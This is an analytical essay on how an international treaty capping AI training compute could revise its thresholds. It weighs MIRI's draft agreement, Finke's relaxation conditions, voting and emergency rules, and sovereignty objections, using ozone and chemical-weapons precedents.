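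*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, contains unusually detailed rules for revising a threshold quickly. It is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives the same figures.

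The main limit, 10^24 FLOP, is low by current standards. MIRI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much. They set the limit low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. If models become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP with the methods available when the treaty is signed, the parties have 25 months at g = 3, or 15 at g = 6, before a training run at the limit becomes dangerous.

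Other proposals start much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them specify thresholds, and their limits for prohibited training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Better methods would take more than six years at g = 3, or nearly four at g = 6, to offset that thousandfold difference. The initial threshold may therefore matter more than the speed of later revisions.

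Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, oversees a technical body led by a Director-General. The technical body can change the thresholds, but either Council member can veto a change. In urgent cases, the Director-General can immediately change the thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

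Under the draft, an ordinary change stands unless the United States or China vetoes it, while an emergency change lapses unless both approve it. The draft sets no deadline for vetoing an ordinary change, so a developer could not be sure when a new threshold was final.

The Council can also amend the main articles by consensus. Other parties may send it recommendations, but they have no vote, and the amendment takes effect without their ratification. A party that objects can withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large chip clusters. This procedure goes further than any of the existing ones described above for every state except the United States and China. Even under the Montreal Protocol, a majority cannot impose a treaty amendment on the minority.

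### Two gaps in the draft

The draft does not restrict the emergency power to tightening the thresholds. The Director-General may use it where "inaction poses a security risk", and someone could argue that this justifies a higher limit too. For example, a country outside the agreement might be about to overtake the parties, or the parties might want a stronger model to find flaws in their own software. MIRI's researchers probably did not intend this use, since they present the consensus rule as a protection against pressure to relax the thresholds, but the change would not need consensus for 30 days.

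A mistaken loosening of the limit could do lasting damage in thirty days. At full theoretical speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, more than twice the draft's limit. A cluster of 100,000 could perform 2.6 × 10^26. The old limit would return at the end of the month, but any model trained in the meantime would still exist. A mistaken tightening would only delay developers by a month. The drafters could avoid this risk by allowing emergency changes only if they tighten the limit.

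They should also decide whether the Director-General may reissue the same change on day 31. The Council can dismiss the Director-General, but its decisions require consensus, so one member could block the dismissal of an official whose emergency measures it liked. The other member might be able to veto the reissued change, but it is unclear whether the general veto applies during the 30 days.

The other gap is in the list of articles the technical body may adjust. Article III gives it a role in changing the definitions and procedures needed to carry out Articles IV to VII, IX and X, and Article XIV has the same list. Both omit Article VIII, on restricted research, even though the emergency power covers research restrictions and Article VIII itself allows the technical body to modify those restrictions by the process in Article III.

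Suppose the technical body wants to restrict a new training method and there is no emergency. If its ordinary power extends to Article VIII, the restriction stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. Under a narrower reading of that power, the restriction is an amendment, and both governments have to approve it. Either government can block it under both readings, but under the narrower one it can do so by failing to decide. The list in Article XIV begins with "such as", which favours the wider reading. A state whose companies profited from the method would presumably argue for the narrower one.

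The threshold figures have a milder version of the same problem. They are in Article II, which is on neither list, but Article IV lets the technical body modify them. Adding Articles II and VIII to both lists would remove the doubt.

### What happens when the parties cannot agree

MIRI's emergency power is mainly for tightening limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when states should relax them. The paper calls a condition for raising the compute limit a "relaxation condition" and envisages a series of gradual increases. It grades possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have a good precedent.

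A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but Finke rates its accuracy as low because AI does not become safe just because five years have passed. Finke gives a high accuracy rating only to progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. This criterion rates lower on verifiability, and no earlier treaty offers much of a model for it. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in the paper's survey contains specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

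One of Finke's examples shows how easily a test of preparedness could mislead the parties. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had raised its compute limit after the first result, the parties would have learned of their mistake within a week of the public challenge opening, but larger training runs might already have been under way.

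*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) discusses restricting the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident that they are safe. A treaty that left this judgement to experts would still have to name them and define what counts as confidence. Finke points out that governments may weigh the risks differently from an expert council, for example by caring more about unemployment, and may refuse to join if the council can overrule them.

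Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes the relaxation conditions. These conditions would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, so the old limit stays if the United States and China cannot agree on a new one, whereas Finke's limit disappears if the parties cannot agree on conditions or an extension. The threat of expiry may push the parties towards a compromise, but a state that wants no limit only has to wait. The MIRI default is safer for a treaty on catastrophic risks, although a fixed limit protects less over time. Over five years, it becomes 243 times more permissive at g = 3 and 7,776 times at g = 6, without any vote to relax it. Finke's gradual increases would loosen the limit further.

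How quickly an annex must change also depends on the notice period for withdrawal. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, so that a party could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months. If withdrawal takes four months and a revision takes 12, a government that wants a looser limit can escape the current one sooner by leaving, and its threat to leave will give it leverage in every negotiation.

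Aarne and Petrie expect the limits on clusters of chips without flexHEGs to be renegotiated continuously. States would tighten the limits if oversight of those clusters worked badly or if models trained on them proved more dangerous than expected, and would relax the limits if oversight worked well.

If the rules are built into the devices, a software update could apply a new training limit to every participating data centre at once. That would avoid delays like Canada's after the chemical weapons schedules changed. It would not make governments agree any faster, and continuous talks with no deadline could go on indefinitely while the old limit became outdated. Aarne and Petrie's suggestion for registering chips is more useful here. They would set a low registration threshold, because a register is cheap and makes it easier to extend supervision later. If smaller clusters were already registered,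 tightening a limit would take less time.

### Designing the revision clause

Erben and colleagues considered a formula tied to the largest known training run. A treaty could instead lower the threshold by a factor of three each year unless the parties vote otherwise. The error after t years would then be (g/3)^t. If g turned out to be 6, the threshold would be too lenient by a factor of 8 after three years, compared with 216 for a fixed threshold. If g turned out to be 1.5, it would be too strict by a factor of 8.

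A compute limit that falls automatically needs a floor. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the limit would reach 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week at full speed. Below that level, governments would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. The parties would do better to decide openly whether they want that than to let it happen automatically.

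Reviewing the formula every six months, starting each time with tests of models trained within the treaty's limits, would keep its errors small. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference only every three years, by which time an unrevised threshold would be off by a factor of 27 or 216, though the technical body can propose changes in between. The draft also lets the body test these models, which would give it good evidence for its proposals. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP began to do what had recently taken 10^24, the body could measure directly how far the threshold had drifted.

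Emergency changes are best kept for jumps. Thirty days is a short time for two rival governments to examine secret technical evidence and agree on a response. With a 90-day period, the new threshold would still drift by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.6 before it lapsed, so the extra time would have little effect on accuracy. It would, however, burden developers whose projects had to wait.

The parties could also require a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it. As with the emergency power, the reason is that a model trained under too loose a limit cannot easily be recalled, especially if others have copied it, while a project delayed by too strict a limit can usually go ahead later. In a council of ten, tightening a limit might require seven votes and loosening it nine.

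With only two members, a majority means both, so the only way to make tightening easier is to let either member do it alone. The United States would be reluctant to give China that power. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the government that is behind gains more from stopping the next round of training. Capping unilateral cuts, perhaps at a factor of two a year, would reduce the danger of abuse. The United States might still prefer a larger council, in which it could be outvoted but no single rival could impose a limit.

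Unequal majorities can also make mistakes permanent. If seven members of a council of ten tighten a limit because of a faulty study, two of them can later block a correction. The treaty could require the council to confirm each tightening after a year, when the evidence should be better. If the vote failed, the previous limit would return.

### The case against speed

The strongest reason for caution is that the parties will often be wrong about g. If they cut a limit sixfold because of an early estimate, and a better estimate shows that methods improved only twofold, they will have set the limit at a third of the level needed and banned some models unnecessarily. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software went through a yearly process with specialist review, yet the mistake in it still took four years to correct. A body that acted within weeks would have less time to hear from the people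 who could spot such an error.

Some changes also take longer to carry out than to adopt. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days after it enters into force to find, list and consolidate every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s. If the Director-General used the emergency power to lower that threshold to 8 H100s, governments would have to find many more clusters, and the change could lapse after 30 days, when the search had barely started. A lower training limit is faster to apply because it affects projects that inspectors already know about.

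Frequent decisions give lobbyists more opportunities. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing the limit, whatever its purpose, and others may try to keep restrictions that are no longer necessary. A review every six months would give both groups ten decisions to influence in five years. Each would matter less than a single decision after five years, particularly if the treaty capped how far the limit could move at once. But small delegations might struggle to keep up with ten technical negotiations, while the largest companies would have staff for all of them.

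A sudden change can also put a training run over the limit while it is in progress. If the limit falls from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP when a developer has already used 7 × 10^23, stopping the run wastes most of the money spent on it. If the treaty exempts every run in progress, developers will hurry to start large ones before each review.

The harm from exempting runs already in progress depends on the size of the limit. At full theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so if that were the limit, few runs would be in progress on any given date and exempting them would do little harm. At a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a run on 100,000 H100s would take almost four months. A treaty with the higher limit could exempt only runs that inspectors had approved before anyone proposed the change, and could require developers to pause those runs for tests at the new limit.

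## Sovereignty objections and the replies to them

A fast revision gives governments little time to examine a change before it binds them, and some governments object to being bound this way however much time they have. They appeal to sovereignty, a state's right to govern itself without outside orders. Finke ranks sovereignty second, after accuracy, among the qualities that a condition for relaxing an AI limit should have, and warns that a state with too little freedom inside an agreement is more likely to violate it.

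Four different arguments go under the name of sovereignty, and a good reply to one may do nothing to answer the others.

### What governments have said

The United States has rejected international control of AI in similar words for more than a year. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated this position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

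On 23 September 2026 Kratsios told the Security Council that "a global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf".

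Kratsios was not discussing treaty annexes, and the United States accepts fast-track revision on other subjects. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol bind it, and it co-sponsored the Novichok proposal under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also objects to AI governance for reasons other than sovereignty. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The administration also doubts the danger. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Finke notes that states accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented level of international control, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. American objections to an AI treaty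 might also weaken if the government came to fear the technology more.

China's objection is to who controls AI, not to international rules as such. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation at the September 2026 meeting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as saying that AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game". As far as is known, China has not said whether it would let other states outvote it on a compute limit.

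At the Council's debate on 24 September 2025, according to the published UN transcript, Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, named sovereignty, including control over a country's own data, as the first of three concerns that any global dialogue on AI must address. He said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of the world's capacity to store and process data. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", but his first request was for clear global standards written with the participation of every member state. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework. These speeches suggest that some poorer countries worry less about international rules than about having no part in writing them.

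### Does agreeing to a procedure mean agreeing to its results?

The first argument is about consent.

1. A treaty rule binds a state only if the state has consented to it.
2. A state cannot consent to a rule without knowing what the rule is.
3. A state that ratifies a revision procedure does not know which rules the procedure will produce.
4. The state has therefore not consented to those rules, and they should not bind it.

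The second premise is too strong. Two companies that sign an arbitration clause agree to accept a ruling neither can foresee, and the loser cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that it expected to win. States make similar commitments, as when they accepted the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

The strength of this reply depends on how tightly the treaty limits the procedure. If a treaty lets a committee lower a compute threshold in line with measured efficiency gains, but never below 10^23 FLOP, a parliament that ratifies it knows the lowest threshold it could face. A parliament that ratifies a treaty letting the committee take "any measure it considers necessary" has agreed to little more than trusting the committee. MIRI's draft comes close to this second kind for most states, since the United States and China could amend its main articles without anyone else's ratification.

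International lawyers, including Jutta Brunnée, Nico Krisch and Laurence Helfer, have long debated how far treaty bodies can make rules without fresh consent to each one. For an AI treaty, the hard question is how long consent lasts. Finke expects states to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than in other policy areas. A government might accept a floor of 10^23 FLOP while models of that size are of little use, then find ten years later that they could run much of its economy. All treaties outlive some of their assumptions, but an AI treaty could do so within a single parliament. The consent argument therefore succeeds against an open-ended clause, but not against a narrow one that a state can eventually escape or renegotiate.

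### Who makes the law at home

Kratsios's remark about the American people's representatives belongs to a second argument.

1. The rules that bind citizens and companies should come from legislators whom the voters can remove.
2. Most of the delegates who revise a treaty annex represent other countries, so a country's own voters cannot remove them.
3. Fast-track revision lets these delegates change binding rules without a vote in the national legislature.
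4. It therefore takes lawmaking away from the people's representatives.

The third premise is mistaken because a revised annex can bind a state without binding the companies in it. Whether it also binds them depends on national law, and the legislature decides how closely that law follows the treaty. American experience with the ozone treaty shows that this leaves a legislature with a lot of control, and that the results can be awkward.

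Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990. In the U.S. Code's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection*, the Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force". On a natural reading, a new adjustment changes what the Act refers to without another vote in Congress.

Congress could take back the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) authority to enforce later treaty changes, and it did so for methyl bromide. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1997 that industrial countries would stop using the chemical by 2005. Congress then told the EPA to apply a schedule no stricter than the one in the Protocol on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later moved the deadline to 2003, the new date would have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA could not have enforced it under that provision.

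The same phase-out led to a federal appeals court ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Protocol lets the parties permit "critical uses" of methyl bromide after the deadline. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for the following year, with up to 7,659 from new production and the rest from stocks. They also said that countries should permit new production only where stocks were insufficient. The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the American stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

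The judges held that the parties' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. Otherwise, they reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. They imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, under which delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, they reasoned, would say that the delegates had changed American law. The judges regarded the methyl bromide decisions as political commitments, which other countries could enforce only by negotiation.

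The ruling did not settle whether Congress can accept future adjustments in advance, the most important question for an annex. Both sides agreed that the decisions in the case were not adjustments, and Judge Harry Edwards, who wrote separately, called the holding "precise and limited". Someone challenging an adjustment could borrow the court's reasoning, because the Senate does not approve adjustments either. The government could reply that the Protocol expressly makes adjustments binding and that Congress expressly included them in the Act, neither of which was true of the conditions on critical uses.

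*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, said that commentators were especially interested in the ruling's constitutional passage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations* described the ruling as potentially important for how the United States carries out its treaties.

The court cited articles by Julian Ku and Edward Swaine as evidence of a significant debate. Broadly, Ku and Curtis Bradley have stressed the constitutional problems of giving international bodies power over American law, while Swaine and Oona Hathaway have been more willing to defend such delegation. Defenders can argue that legislators made the democratic choice when they approved the treaty and its revision clause, but critics can reply that legislators voting once on a procedure cannot weigh the drawbacks of a rule that nobody has yet proposed.

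Congress could avoid much of the constitutional doubt by directing an American agency to issue its own rule after each revision, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does with the Wassenaar lists. An American official would then make the law, and American courts could review the rule. However, each revision would take effect in American law months later, because the agency would need that time to issue its rule.

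Legislatures can also demand information before a change takes effect. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 and attached 28 conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Condition 23 of the resolution (U.S. Senate, 1997) requires the president to notify the Foreign Relations Committee within ten days after the OPCW's Director-General circulates a proposal to add to the schedules. The president must then report on the likely effects on industry, national security and inspection duties. The report is due 60 days after the proposal circulates or 30 days after the Executive Council recommends it, whichever comes first. Before the Council acts, the president must also consult the Senate on whether to object.

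These steps fit within the Convention's own timetable. If the Director-General had circulated the Novichok proposal on the day it arrived, 16 October 2018, the notice would have been due on 26 October and the report on 15 December. The Council made its recommendation a month later, and the period for objections lasted another three months. The condition gives the Senate no veto, but senators who persuade the president to object can at least force a debate, because a single objection sends a proposal to the full Conference.

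Ordinary amendments can bind even the parties that abstained, so a US delegate who abstained could let an amendment bind the country without the Senate's approval. Condition 6 prevents this by requiring the United States to attend every amendment conference and vote yes or no. A no vote defeats the amendment, and after a yes vote it cannot take effect until the United States ratifies it.

With fast-track arrangements like these, a legislature keeps most of its power, but its inaction no longer blocks a change as it does under ratification. It has to act in time to stop the change, or leave the government in breach of the treaty. A well-staffed Senate committee can do this, but a small parliament that meets for a few months a year may learn of a new threshold only after it has taken effect.

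### Majorities and leading states

The third argument concerns unequal power. A rule is fair to the states it binds only if each has a reasonable share in making it, and AI capability is so concentrated that no simple voting rule seems to provide this. In a treaty with 150 parties and a two-thirds rule, 100 governments whose countries have no large AI developers could halt the biggest projects in the United States while losing little in the short term themselves. If the drafters prevent this by putting the leading AI states in charge, as MIRI's draft does, well over 100 governments have to obey limits they had no vote on.

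Countries without AI developers have a stake because an accident abroad could kill their citizens. This justifies giving them a vote, but not letting them decide alone. A requirement for a separate majority among the leading AI states, modelled on the Montreal Protocol's London rule, would stop countries without developers from imposing limits that burden only others.

The objection from states outside the council is harder to answer. Defenders of a council of leading states can point out that Algeria and Somalia have no say today over what developers train in California or Beijing, so a limit set by the United States and China would still make both countries safer. But the limit would also apply to any developer Algeria might have in future, while the leading states would presumably keep the models they had trained before the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divided its parties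 into five states with nuclear weapons and the rest without, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. An AI treaty that preserved the leading states' advantage could likewise lose the countries best placed to catch up.

A double majority would give the other states a veto as a group, but not the technology itself. Attaf's third concern was equal access to AI, and a promise to share the benefits of existing models might do more to win over countries like his than more voting power over a threshold.

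The dialogue between the United States and China already risks excluding other countries. If the testing practices they plan to exchange became a treaty's capability tests, every other party would have to accept tests it had no part in designing. The two countries would give up little by bringing others into that work early, since the tests do not yet bind anyone.

### Small steps by experts

The fourth argument, suggested by Kratsios's warning about "drift", is that experts can propose a series of changes that each look modest beside the previous one. If nobody compares the result with what the parties ratified, the experts can end up with powers that no legislature would have granted in a single vote.

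Small errors can accumulate in this way even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose better training methods justify dividing a compute threshold by 1.5 each year, but a cautious committee divides it by 2. Each new threshold is only a quarter lower than that year's gain would justify, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. After ten years, the threshold is about 18 times stricter than the gains justify.

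The treaty could guard against this by requiring each proposal to state the total change since ratification, and by capping both that total and each step. The parties would also need a fixed statement of purpose to compare the annex with. In condition 24 on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate insisted that the understanding of the treaty it shared with the executive remains binding unless the president resubmits the treaty. This prevents a president from quietly accepting a wider reading, but each of 150 parliaments could hold a different understanding. Defining catastrophe in the treaty's main articles, which a committee cannot change, would give them all the same reference point.

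There are more examples of powers to update annexes being neglected than of overreach. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than 20 years to update their schedules for the first time, and the European Commission appears never to have used its power over the AI Act's threshold. Governments also notice attempts to widen an annex, as the objection to compulsory payments under the IMO's shipping rules shows. But in the treaty regimes described earlier, governments make the final decisions and experts advise them. MIRI's draft would let a technical body change the thresholds itself, subject to American and Chinese vetoes, and the older treaties are a poor guide to how such a body would behave. The fourth argument is therefore a serious objection to letting experts decide, but a weaker one to letting governments decide on expert advice.

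### What the safeguards cost

Each objection has at least one safeguard that answers it fairly well. The safeguards differ in how much they slow updates or reduce the treaty's coverage.

| Safeguard | Objection it mainly meets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ratified range within which a number may move | Consent, growth of mandate | No delay inside the range, but a new ratification at its end |
| Double majority | Unequal power | Either group can block a change |
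| Veto for each leading state | Consent, for those states only | One refusal stops a change for everyone |
| Opt-out | Consent | The state that opts out may be the source of most of the risk |
| Expiry date | Consent that has aged | The limit disappears if the parties cannot agree to renew it |
| Notice to legislatures | Domestic lawmaking | Almost none if it runs alongside other time limits |
| Withdrawal | All four, as a last resort | The treaty loses the state altogether |

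Notifying legislatures offers the most protection for the delay it adds, because legislators can study a proposal while diplomats and experts do the same. Vetoes can delay updates the most, since a single government can block a change indefinitely, as Russia has reportedly done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

A pre-ratified range lets the parties adjust a threshold without new ratification, but only until they reach the end of the range. For example, a parliament might approve any threshold between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, with the treaty starting at 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the parties can lower the threshold to match for about four years and two months before they reach 10^23. If it falls sixfold, they have about two years and seven months. Any further reduction needs a new ratification, which took the United States six years for the Kigali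 Amendment.

A wider range would last longer, but a parliament's consent to it would mean less. To last ten years, the range would have to allow a 59,000-fold cut at the slower rate and a 60-million-fold cut at the faster one. The larger cut would permit a limit that a single H100 chip could reach in under three minutes, and a parliament that ratified such a range would have consented to almost any limit. Asking parliaments to ratify a narrower range would be more honest. The treaty could also require the parties to start ratifying the next range once the threshold had fallen to 10^24, halfway down the range in powers of ten. That would give them 25 months at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one.

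Withdrawal clauses are common in weapons treaties. Finke's survey includes several that let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, under such a clause in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many states still do not recognise the withdrawal.

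Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without a withdrawal clause generally has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Finke would omit the clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. But governments that worry about sovereignty will probably insist on one, and their parliaments may accept a stronger revision procedure if they know their country can leave.

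### A training run that becomes unlawful

The objections are easiest to weigh when a revision hurts someone. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP. On 1 March, a company in a country called Dorland starts a lawful six-month run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On 15 April, the other parties outvote Dorland and lower the limit to 5 × 10^24, with effect three months later. By 15 July, the company has used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, three-quarters of the planned total, and Dorland will breach the treaty if it lets the run continue.

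The strength of Dorland's complaint about consent depends on what Dorland ratified. If its parliament approved a range that went down to 10^24, it accepted the possibility of this limit, and the company could have read the same clause before it started. If the treaty only allowed a committee to "update" the figure, Dorland's complaint is much stronger.

Whether the company has to stop depends on Dorland's law. If the statute refers to the treaty limit as revised, the run becomes illegal on 15 July. If it contains the old figure, the company can lawfully continue until the legislature changes it. A US court that followed the methyl bromide ruling might well refuse to stop the run based on the parties' vote alone. Dorland would still be in breach, because the Vienna Convention does not let a state use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

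The vote would look unfair if Dorland's run were the only one in the world between the two limits. Requiring a separate majority of leading AI states might not help, since the others in that group compete with Dorland and would gain from stopping its run. Dorland would be better protected by a rule requiring the parties to publish evidence that models trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP pose the danger defined in the treaty.

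Dorland's other options would affect everyone else to different degrees. If it had a right to opt out, it could reject the new limit before 15 July, and the run would finish on time. If withdrawal required four months' notice and Dorland gave it on the day of the vote, the company would have to pause only from 15 July to 15 August. With a 12-month notice period, withdrawal would come too late to save the run.

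A longer delay before the new limit took effect would avoid the conflict without letting anyone leave. With the Montreal Protocol's six-month delay, the limit would apply from 15 October, six weeks after the run ended. But a rival that started a five-month run of the same size the day after the vote could also finish before the limit applied. The threshold would drift by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 during the delay, and if the evidence showed a real danger, the parties would have allowed at least two dangerous models.

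The cost to the company is a good reason for notice periods, and perhaps for compensation, but it does not give Dorland a right to finish the run whatever the risk. If the model could cause a catastrophe abroad, the other parties have a sovereignty claim too, because governing themselves includes protecting their citizens from harm caused by a company in Dorland. Good evidence of danger would therefore greatly weaken Dorland's otherwise strong objection.
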